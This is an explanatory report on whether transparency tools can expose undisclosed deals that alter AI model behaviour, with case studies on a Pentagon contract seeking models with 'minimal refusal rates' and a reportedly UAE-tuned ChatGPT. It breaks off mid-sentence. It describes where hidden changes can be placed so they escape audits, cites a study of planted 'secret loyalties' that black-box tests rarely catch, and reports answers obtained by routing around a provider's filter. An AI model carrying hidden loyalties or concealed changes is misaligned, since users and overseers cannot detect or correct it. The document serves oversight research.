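# Can transparency mechanisms reveal deals that change how an AI model behaves?

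## How a deal can change a model, and what outsiders can see

AI developers set most of the rules for how their models behave, but outside parties also press for changes. A government may want a chatbot to avoid certain subjects, and a person with a legal claim may want it to stop repeating a false story. A deal is an agreement, settlement or accepted demand between a developer and an outside party that affects how a model behaves. Users may never learn of it. The parties can leave the whole deal, or one awkward clause, out of the documents they show to the public or to an auditor. The part they leave out is a side agreement.

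In a hypothetical case, a government complains to a developer that its chatbot is disrespectful about the country's president, and threatens to block the service. To keep the market, the developer agrees by phone to soften the chatbot's answers about the president. Neither side announces the agreement. Before the call, a user who asked whether the president's family had profited from state contracts got a list of the allegations, with dates and company names. A month later, a user who asks the same question gets two sentences about differing views and a suggestion to consult official sources.

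Governments complain about chatbots in this way, and the known complaints are mostly public. A Turkish court blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after the authorities said it had insulted President Erdogan (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* counts the posts blocked from February 2025 to August 2026, which concerned matters such as favouritism in public hiring and fake diplomas. Those orders removed individual posts but did not change the model. In India, a minister called an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Modi "malicious", and the government then told AI platforms to permit no bias and to report what they had done (Internet Governance Project, 2024). Such a complaint might be followed by a private deal.

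### Five places to make the change

A deployed chatbot has several parts, and the developer in the example could honour the request in any of them.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on sample answers that treat the president gently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the weights stays in every later copy of the model, while a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service. If the developer chose fine-tuning and used the same weights everywhere, users on other continents would get the gentle answers too.

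A system prompt is a set of text instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. A developer could carry out a deal by adding one line, such as "When a user asks about the president, give the government's position first." OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than further training.

A router is software that selects which model answers a request. The router in ChatGPT, as OpenAI described it in 2025, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation. The developer in the example could send questions about the president to a blander model without changing the product's name on the screen, so users may not notice the switch. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation by one individual, lex-au,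 reports that some users discovered in September 2025 that ChatGPT was passing certain messages to a model OpenAI had not documented. Earlier that month, OpenAI had mentioned a routing system for users in acute distress, but had not linked it to this model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that when the US developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, professional testers also could not readily tell whether the new model or a weaker one had answered them.

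Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model to use. If the developer removes the two newspapers that broke the contracts story from its search index, the model will faithfully summarise the documents that remain. The weights and the system prompt will contain no evidence of the deal.

An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or edits its answers, and similar filters screen incoming requests. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, encountered such filters while testing models on company annual reports. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 financial questions as "high risk" when Spörer used Moonshot's own interface. Spörer then sent the same requests to the same vendor through a third-party service, and all 20 were answered. Eight of the questions concerned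 Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter was also blocking harmless questions by mistake.

Spörer's comparison ties the refusals to the access route and shows that the weights alone don't explain them. Testers can seldom separate the two so clearly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Chinese models on questions about Taiwan and took error codes from one of them, Qwen3 Max, as a sign that a filter had blocked the question before it reached the model. But the study used cloud services throughout, and the paper acknowledges that it may not have fully separated filtering in the service from censorship in the weights.

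### Deals and their lookalikes

A developer's own policy choice could produce the same softened answer as a deal, and Claude Fable 5 was subject to both within a month. At its release on 9 June 2026, it had safeguards that weakened its help with building advanced AI models. Hyrax (2026) quotes the methods from Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release: altered prompts, "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and light fine-tuning. Users could not see these at work. Developers protested and Anthropic apologised publicly within days, according to aicentral in *Grounded*. No public account suggests that an outside party asked for the restrictions.

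On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic and the government announced a deal. As part of it, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic added guardrails that block some cybersecurity queries and route them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

A publicly known legal duty is not a deal, even if it produces the same behaviour as one. For example, a published Chinese rule requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. In the US, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a public memorandum from the White House budget director, instructs federal agencies to write truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models.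 A private understanding about how strictly to apply either rule would be a deal.

An employee's unauthorised change also falls outside the definition, even if a friend in a ministry asked for it, because the company has agreed to nothing. From outside, it would look much like the invented case. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* suggests that developers describe their protections against unauthorised edits to the system prompt, and this similarity is one reason to do so.

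### Detection, attribution and terms

Anyone looking for a deal has to answer three questions, and answering one still leaves the next open: whether the model's behaviour changed (detection), whether an outside party asked for the change (attribution), and what the two sides agreed (terms).

Suppose a researcher saved the chatbot's answers to several hundred questions about heads of government and now asks the same questions again. This is a differential test, in which the tester puts the same questions to two versions, or in two places or on two dates, and compares the answers statistically. The answers about this president have become shorter and vaguer, while those about the neighbouring countries' leaders have not changed. The researcher has detected a change but cannot tell from the test whether a deal caused it. The developer may have become more cautious on its own after a libel scare,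 or the latest training data may contain more state media.

Liu and colleagues faced this limit even with a much better experiment than most outsiders could run. They gave models requests that were identical except for the country concerned, and found that Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China. A published regulation was consistent with this pattern, but they declined to say that it had caused the refusals, because a model's origin also comes with particular training data and design choices.

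Now suppose a minister tells a journalist about a productive conversation with the company. The case for attributing the chatbot's behavior to a deal looks much stronger, but the terms are no clearer. The promise might cover only the president or the whole cabinet, and it might lapse after the election. The company might also have agreed to report which users ask about the contracts, which no test of the chatbot's answers would reveal.

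The Fable 5 agreement had the same gap for a while, although its parties were publicly known. On the day the government lifted its order, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made. Anthropic then described a new classifier, a program that sorts requests, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding requests than before. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also committed to giving federal authorities future models to test before release. Even so, some users whose basic biology questions were blocked in July had no way to trace the cause. The model had had restrictions on biology since its launch, before any agreement.

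Outsiders can also learn about a deal before they can tell whether it has changed a model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays reporting by The Information that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the Pentagon's request. Outsiders therefore know who made the deal and one important term, but they can't test whether Google has changed any settings under the contract because it covers classified work.

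### What each mechanism can reach

A model specification, or spec, is a developer's public document describing how its models should behave. Prompt disclosure means publishing the system prompt, and a change log lists what the developer changed and when. Outside tests are usually black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Auditors may get more access, such as to training data, internal records or the weights. Whistleblowers are insiders who report what they know. The table shows what each mechanism can reveal in principle, if the people behind it are honest and thorough.

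| Mechanism | Weights | System prompt | Router | Retrieval | Output filter | Outside party and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Intended behaviour only | Intended behaviour only | Intended behaviour only | Intended behaviour only | Intended behaviour only | Only if the developer states them |
| Prompt disclosure | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the prompt mentions them |
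| Change log | If logged | If logged | If logged | If logged | If logged | Only if the log gives reasons |
| Black-box test | Effects | Effects | Effects | Effects | Effects | No |
| Audit with inside access | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If contracts and correspondence are in scope |
| Whistleblower | If they know | If they know | If they know | If they know | If they know | If they know |

Black-box tests have the widest reach across the five places, because a change that matters to users has to appear in some of the model's answers. But the tester has to think to ask about this particular president, and often won't be able to tell a filter from fine-tuning. Audits rate only "partly" on the weights because nobody can read billions of numbers as if they were instructions. Auditors can learn more from the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied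 secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular principal (the person or body the model serves). It found that black-box methods seldom exposed a loyalty that researchers had planted, while checks on the training data did so reliably.

The documents contain only what the developer is willing to write down. Chan observes that a published spec is unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviour, so a model may follow its spec perfectly and still behave objectionably. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), and when one is published, readers have to trust that it is the prompt in use. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware that identifies the software or data it is running, could confirm that the published prompt is in use, but it would not reveal a doctored search index unless the statement also covered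 the index.

AI companies have generally disclosed little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including change logs, system prompts, regional policy variations, government contracts and whistleblower protection. The average score was about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier.

A large customer can demand more information than the public can. Vought's memorandum allows agencies to ask a vendor about its system prompts, its filters and any modification made to comply with another government's regulation. The developer in the invented case could truthfully answer "none" to the last item, because a telephone call is not a regulation. Vendors give their answers to the agency, not to users, and the memorandum exempts national security systems.

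### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is legitimate. If a defence ministry publishes which filters a contractor has relaxed, its adversaries can read that too. Developers treat training methods as trade secrets, and Chan notes that a public list of monitoring metrics could help attackers undermine safety filters. Someone who settles with a developer over a false accusation in a chatbot's answers also has a privacy interest, because a detailed public notice would repeat the accusation.

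These are mostly reasons for withholding details, and the case for hiding that a deal exists is weaker. The public knows about the White House's 2026 framework for frontier AI models, but only the participating companies get the details, according to The Morning Dispatch. Outsiders cannot judge from what is public whether the framework affects how any model behaves. In the case of the president, disclosure would somewhat embarrass the government and might lose the developer a market, but neither harm is comparable to revealing a military secret.

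Users have more at stake. Readers of a state newspaper know to discount what it prints about the president, but the chatbot's users may have picked it because it seemed independent. It is also harder for them to discover the change together. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only the user who made a request sees the refusal. Developers can label refusals, and Anthropic gives software customers a code that identifies the policy area. A softened answer has no label, and its reader may think it is complete.

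Few secret deals over model behaviour have been confirmed, which could mean that few exist or that the parties have kept them hidden. Much of the evidence on transparency mechanisms therefore comes from other cases, such as changes that developers made on their own initiative and experiments in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour and then tried to find it. These cases are a fair way to assess detection, since a test that misses an unannounced in-house change would also miss the same change made at a minister's request. They are much less useful for assessing whether a mechanism can reveal who requested a change or what the parties agreed, because most of them involved no outside party.

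## The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI and the limits of published specifications

In one well-documented case, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse a request. The public knows this because a news outlet sued for the contract papers. OpenAI and the department deny that the signed contract contains this term, and the government has either blacked out or not released the pages that would show whether it does.

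### From four prototypes to a classified contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, much of it heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the military on their models, and the military could give them test data and mission briefings in return. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, puts the sum actually obligated to OpenAI at $2 million and dates its contract to mid-June.

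All four contracts provided for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The military was therefore paying for changes to models as well as access to them, which the brief announcements by the companies and the Pentagon had not made clear.

Early in 2026 the department wanted to extend the agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March and banned its services from government use, a decision a federal judge later overturned. OpenAI signed its own agreement for the classified networks on 27 February, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed".

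### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released excerpts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols. OpenAI also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check for violations. Employees with security clearances would stay involved. The company wrote that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models.

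OpenAI's red lines are stricter than the contract clauses quoted to support them. OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids the system from directing them independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract's limits. The excerpt cites one 2023 directive by its date, but it gives no date for "Department policy", and outsiders cannot check whether another clause does.

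Critics soon found a gap in the surveillance terms. The original text protected "private information", which, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, did not cover location, browsing or financial data bought from brokers. Altman went back to the Pentagon, and the two sides drafted an amendment that bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. OpenAI posted the same wording on 2 March.

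EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the word "intentionally". The US government has long maintained that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, while watching foreigners, so a very large surveillance programme could fit within the amended terms.

OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. The amendment text that OpenAI quoted does not mention those agencies. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the contract contained such a provision. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that only releasing the contract could clear the matter up. OpenAI's head of national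 security, Katrina Mulligan, told one questioner online: "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

Some relevant records were available, but hardly anyone read them. Poulson reports that at the time of the 2 March statement, OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training". Viewing the entry requires an account with the government's procurement site, and Poulson found only one discussion of it written by a human, on LinkedIn. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, so the contract does not contradict the assurance. However, Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, previously led both at the same time.

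Nearly all the language OpenAI released concerns what the department may do with the system. The quoted clauses do not cover how the model should respond to military requests.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on a contract document that used the term "refusal rate", meaning the share of requests that a model declines. The Intercept had obtained the document through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

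The document, numbered P00003, is an updated version of the 2025 contract. Among other things, it requires OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not set a target refusal rate or describe the problem sets or the kinds of request the models should accept.

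A minimal refusal rate could describe very different models, because the rate depends on which requests are counted. It could be minimal for a model that refuses nothing, or for one that helps with every routine task but refuses every request about nerve agents. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might reasonably want fewer refusals in ordinary staff work that involves weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards".

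Two other documents bear on whether OpenAI accepted the term. A form that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. The 27 February version of the contract, which covers the classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The government also blacked out a section called "System Oversight", which does not appear in the papers released for Google and xAI.

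OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the signed contract does not include the phrase. He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed before OpenAI gave feedback, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The government changed its account several times. The Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the attorney told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be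 a draft and spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing". Tiedeman could not say exactly what the document was or why the government had produced it. He promised a full account but then stopped replying.

Days later the attorney said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, with no definite timeline. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". No corrected document appears to have come out by early December 2026.

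There is evidence against the draft explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the released papers is marked as a draft, and Pentagon officials cleared this one for release before the attorney confirmed it. But an agency can release the wrong file, and the attorney may have relied on that same file when confirming it. OpenAI also risked being contradicted by issuing such a specific denial while a lawsuit that could produce the signed contract was still running. The signature form is separate from the contract text, so it shows that the parties signed a P00003 but not which wording they signed.

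The two denials also differ in scope. Bliss referred only to active contracts. If P00003 contained the phrase on 6 February and the parties dropped it on 27 February, Bliss would be right and Evans wrong. Both would be right if the parties had replaced the phrase with other words that had the same effect. The heading in the later version shows that work on mission models stayed in the contract, whatever the redacted definition is.

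OpenAI's denial confirms that an outside party asked for a change in how the models behave, since by Evans's account the Pentagon proposed the wording. The Pentagon also reportedly asked Google for adjusted safety settings in April, so the request to OpenAI looks less like an isolated drafting accident. If the rest of Evans's account is right, though, OpenAI refused and there was no deal on this term.

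### What a reader of the specifications could have learned

The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published four months before the February deal covers "the models that power OpenAI's products, including the API platform", which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. This wording does not make clear whether a model refined for a single government customer counts as one of those products.

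The spec opens with two sets of commitments. The first applies "across all deployments of our models", which on a plain reading includes the Pentagon's. In it, OpenAI says that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate severe harms such as war crimes, weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance. The second set applies only to products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. This set contains the transparency promise, in which OpenAI commits to further disclosure when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for instance through system messages or because of local laws. OpenAI encourages business customers and outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require it.

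OpenAI could therefore have built the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses requests, told the public nothing, and still kept its transparency promise as written.

The spec also lets OpenAI set different rules for different settings. The rules with the most authority are "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them are "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by where it offers the model and who is using it. OpenAI can deliver these through messages that outside developers may never see. With adjusted system rules, a mission model could refuse far less than ChatGPT and still obey every root rule. It could also depart from the root rules altogether, and someone who had only the spec could not tell which of these OpenAI had built.

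A month after the Pentagon deal, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described further limits of the spec, which covers the model but not the whole product and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The spec does not cover layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement, which OpenAI relies on heavily in the Pentagon contract. Because the company has full discretion over its safety stack, it could loosen a filter for the military without changing the spec.

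OpenAI revised the spec again on 29 October 2026, some weeks after the refusal-rate story, and reorganised its guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists changes on matters such as memory, side effects, human oversight and style, but none on government models. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found the opening commitments unchanged. The narrower promise of transparency for consumer products therefore seems to remain.

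A reader of Anthropic's constitution would have faced a similar problem. Chan cites its instruction that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, and thezvi describes the document as centred on character and virtue. Such guidance might help someone predict how Claude would respond to a request about an air strike, but it would not reveal whether a particular customer had negotiated a different version. Anthropic did not treat its model's published character as enough protection, since it insisted on prohibitions in the contract.

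### Reporting whether models follow their specs

Even when a spec clearly covers a model, outsiders often have little evidence that the model follows it. Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, proposes that developers publish this evidence, and lists government and military use among the settings where intended behaviour matters most. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specs.

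Under the proposal, the system card would give a test result for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there isn't one. Developers would keep measuring after release and break the results down, for example by scoring "be honest" separately for not lying and for expressing uncertainty. They would also list serious violations in one public place, recording how severe each was, how they investigated and fixed it, and what they changed to prevent another.

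OpenAI has done some of this. Along with its March 2026 explanation, it released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the spec's statements as possible. It also published a chart of how well successive models complied with each section.

The rest of the proposal concerns how the developer makes a model follow its spec. A company could state what level of adherence it aims for, name an employee responsible for it, and explain how the spec influences the training data. It could also say how it audits that data for secret loyalties and whether employees can report egregious violations. Chan also sees value in comparing plans with practice, because outsiders can take an unjustified departure from the stated process as a sign of weak effort.

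These reports would have revealed little about the mission models if they covered only the models the public uses, since even accurate scores for ChatGPT might not show how a military version behaves. Chan raises but does not answer a more relevant question, whether organisations that deploy or adapt a model should write their own specs. A spec for the Pentagon's models would have to describe the intended refusals, which are probably what the government blacked out.

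Chan also accepts that public documents may need more redactions than the copies sent to a government client. The fuller copies usually let at least one outside party see more, but here that party is the client that asked for fewer refusals, so its access does little to help anyone else.

The largest limitation, which Chan admits, is that a published spec is unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviours. An adherence test compares a model with its spec, so a behaviour the developer leaves out of the spec can't lower the score. Chan warns that pressure to report good scores could even make specs worse, because developers might omit the behaviours they expect to fail or describe them vaguely. Military secrecy would be reason enough for OpenAI to leave the mission models out of its spec, even if it didn't consider them objectionable.

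### Can a published promise prove a breach later?

Even an incomplete commitment might be useful if journalists, courts or employees can compare it with a document that emerges later. The Pentagon case gives this some support. OpenAI had publicly ruled out "guardrails off" models and said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. When P00003 surfaced, its apparent conflict with those statements made it a serious story, and OpenAI responded with a detailed denial. If the executed contract contains the phrase, that denial will be plainly false.

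It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its earlier promises. A model with minimal refusal rates might still have gone through safety training and might still run behind filters, so OpenAI could maintain that its guardrails were on. It could also argue that whatever it removed was not a "key" safeguard. The spec's transparency promise would not help, because it does not cover government customers. Of OpenAI's statements, the one it made after The Intercept had obtained the document would be the easiest to disprove with a signed contract.

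OpenAI's promises have also changed. In July 2026 it published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In an accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it applied the principles to its existing work with the department and said the February restrictions were consistent with them. The principles oppose systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation, but they do not require a human decision on every action, and they leave room for some uses in targeting. A weapon that chose its own targets within limits set by a commander might cross the February red line and still satisfy the July principles. Anyone alleging a breach would first have to establish which text applied.

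The July document lists "model behavior specifications" among the safeguards for sensitive partnerships, so OpenAI may write separate specs for government deployments. It does not commit OpenAI to publishing those specs or the contracts. OpenAI expects its decisions under the principles to build up like case law, but plans to share those precedents "with the company".

Proving a breach also requires a second document to compare with the published commitment. The Intercept got one because a party to the deal was a federal agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Even then, it had to sue, and the government withheld the most important passage. The same law would not have helped it obtain a settlement between OpenAI and a private litigant, or an agreement between OpenAI and a foreign ministry. The argument for published commitments is therefore strongest where a disclosure law already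 covers the other party.

### What each document answered

| Document | Did behaviour change? | Did an outside party ask? | What was agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published excerpts and March amendment | No answer | They name the department but show no request about refusals | Some limits on use |
| P00003 as released | No answer | Yes | Disputed |
| Signature form of 6 February | No answer | No answer by itself | Agreement to a version of P00003, wording unconfirmed |
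| Contract version of 27 February | No answer | It shows that the department was buying work on mission models | Redacted |
| OpenAI's denial | No answer | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Not this term, according to OpenAI |
| Model Spec | Intended behaviour only | No answer | No answer |
| July principles | No answer | No answer | Uses that OpenAI will not support, but no contract terms |

None of the documents shows whether OpenAI ever delivered a model that refuses less. Researchers could normally look for such a change through differential testing, but they cannot access a model on a classified network, and they could not learn how the military's version behaves by testing ChatGPT. OpenAI's cleared employees and the department's testers could run a differential test. Everyone else's best chance of learning more is the "correct document" that the government's lawyer promised, which might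 at least show what the two sides signed.

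## ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates and testing across countries

OpenAI offers its ordinary ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where researchers can question it much as they would anywhere else. In early 2026, OpenAI was reportedly also building a second version for the Emirati government, which outsiders may never be able to use. OpenAI has made detailed promises about how it adapts ChatGPT to a country, but the promises that testers could check apply only to its own consumer products.

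### The version for the government

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported on the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, to tune a version of ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The story relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the project, but OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for the country's government. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

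That claim comes from a single source and describes what the UAE wanted, so it does not establish that OpenAI agreed. When the story came out on 6 February, the parties were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the product "may come with content restrictions". If OpenAI did agree, the outside party to the deal is already known. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

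The UAE could also offer OpenAI investment. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Sam Altman was trying to raise a further $50 billion when the story appeared. This gives OpenAI a reason to please Abu Dhabi, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves.

OpenAI's business in the UAE has grown since then. On 2 November 2026 it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. They involve the state oil company ADNOC, the investment fund Mubadala, the emirate's government and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026) links the agreements to OpenAI's search for billions of dollars from Emirati state investors. The five-year agreement with Inception42 covers the use of OpenAI's technology in government, business and education. The official announcement did not include the value of the contracts.

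The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that, for the government project, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi will convert a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help officials decide on permits and certificates. Officials will be able to trace each assessment to the rule behind it. A first pilot, on food imports, is already running. The models use computing infrastructure inside the UAE.

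None of these accounts mentions a politically tuned ChatGPT. Nor did Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's policy lead for the region, in an interview two days later with WAM, the Emirati state news agency. He listed the areas of cooperation as energy, government, investment and AI deployment, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026). The UAE may also have less need for ChatGPT to handle the local dialect. In October, Inception42 and an Abu Dhabi university launched Jais 3, a family of Arabic models trained on regional dialects, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026).

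OpenAI may have abandoned the tuned version, delivered it quietly or made it part of the five-year agreement. As of early December 2026, no public account appears to have established what happened.

### What OpenAI promised

On the day of the Semafor story, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on localisation, the adaptation of a model to a particular country. The statement does not mention the UAE. In it, OpenAI names one pilot, a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, and says it is exploring others. The statement draws on the Model Spec and, like the Spec, separates promises for every deployment from promises for consumer products.

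| OpenAI's promise | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Its models will not enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Every deployment |
| It will not allow their use for targeted or scaled exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes | Every deployment |
| It will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI | Every deployment |
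| People will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented" | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Each response will flag content omitted because of legal requirements, with the type of information and the reason, but not the content itself | OpenAI's own consumer products |
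| ChatGPT will also identify any information added | OpenAI's own consumer products |

The consumer promises are unusually specific. If ChatGPT followed them in the UAE, users would see what kind of information was missing from an answer and why. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

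OpenAI's promise to flag omissions covers only content left out for legal reasons. If OpenAI dropped a subject at an official's informal request, that promise wouldn't apply, because there would be no legal requirement behind the omission. The promise about substance and balance should rule out such an omission, but if OpenAI broke it, the user would see no label.

The OpenAI spec in force that February also made an exception for legal compliance. In its localisation statement, OpenAI promises to protect the spec's binding rules but does not repeat that exception. OpenAI seems to use "binding" for rules that rank above guidelines, the lowest level of authority. The rule to take an objective point of view ranks above that level, but the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, even though the spec illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square and treats a refusal to answer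 as a violation. Localisation could therefore override the rule against avoiding topics more easily than the rule requiring objectivity. Another rule forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by refusing to discuss controversial topics, but OpenAI could argue that a government's agenda is not the model's own.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also describes a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own deployments. But system messages are only one way to change a model, and OpenAI was reportedly using fine-tuning to change the Emirati version.

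Like a model built for the Pentagon, a chatbot for civil servants seems to fall outside all of the consumer promises. The spec also lets developers choose a political position for the model. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the spec acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. The spec would seem to allow an instruction to answer as a supporter of the monarchy on the same terms. Under the October 2026 revision, users and developers can still explicitly request a perspective, as Infobae reported.

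The ban on manipulation would still apply, because it covers every deployment, but people could disagree about what counts as manipulation. An assistant that drafts a ministry's letters in the ministry's own voice doesn't manipulate anyone. If the government offered the same model to schools or built it into an app for residents, critics would have a much stronger case that it was manipulative. The consumer promises might still not apply, because OpenAI would not be providing the service directly to consumers.

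OpenAI's best answer is its spec's statement that people can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. Semafor reported that the global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, so an official who doubted an answer could ask the global version the same question. This safeguard is useful to someone who knows the two versions differ.

### How to test one country against another

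The consumer version of ChatGPT is the one outsiders can use to check OpenAI's promises. To find out whether it responds to questions about the UAE's rulers differently in Abu Dhabi and in Dublin, researchers could run a differential test in six steps.

1. They write the questions and fix the exact wording before they see any answers. They include matching questions about other monarchies, so that they don't mistake a general increase in caution for special treatment of the UAE.
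2. They vary country, account and language separately. First, testers in the two cities use the same kind of account and ask in English. Then they keep the city and language fixed and compare accounts registered in different countries. Finally they keep the city and account fixed and compare English with Arabic.
3. They turn off memory and personalisation, open a new conversation for each question and run the tests in both cities during the same hours. An update to ChatGPT halfway through should then affect both sets of answers. (Comparing one date with another is a separate problem.)
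4. They repeat the questions, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may refuse once and answer the next time.
5. They give the answers to readers who don't know which city each one came from. The readers classify them as full answers, partial answers, refusals or errors, and note any legal label.
6. They compare the rates statistically and correct for the number of topics.

The number of questions they need depends on the size of the difference they hope to find. For refusal rates of p₁ in one country and p₂ in the other, the approximate number of prompts per country is

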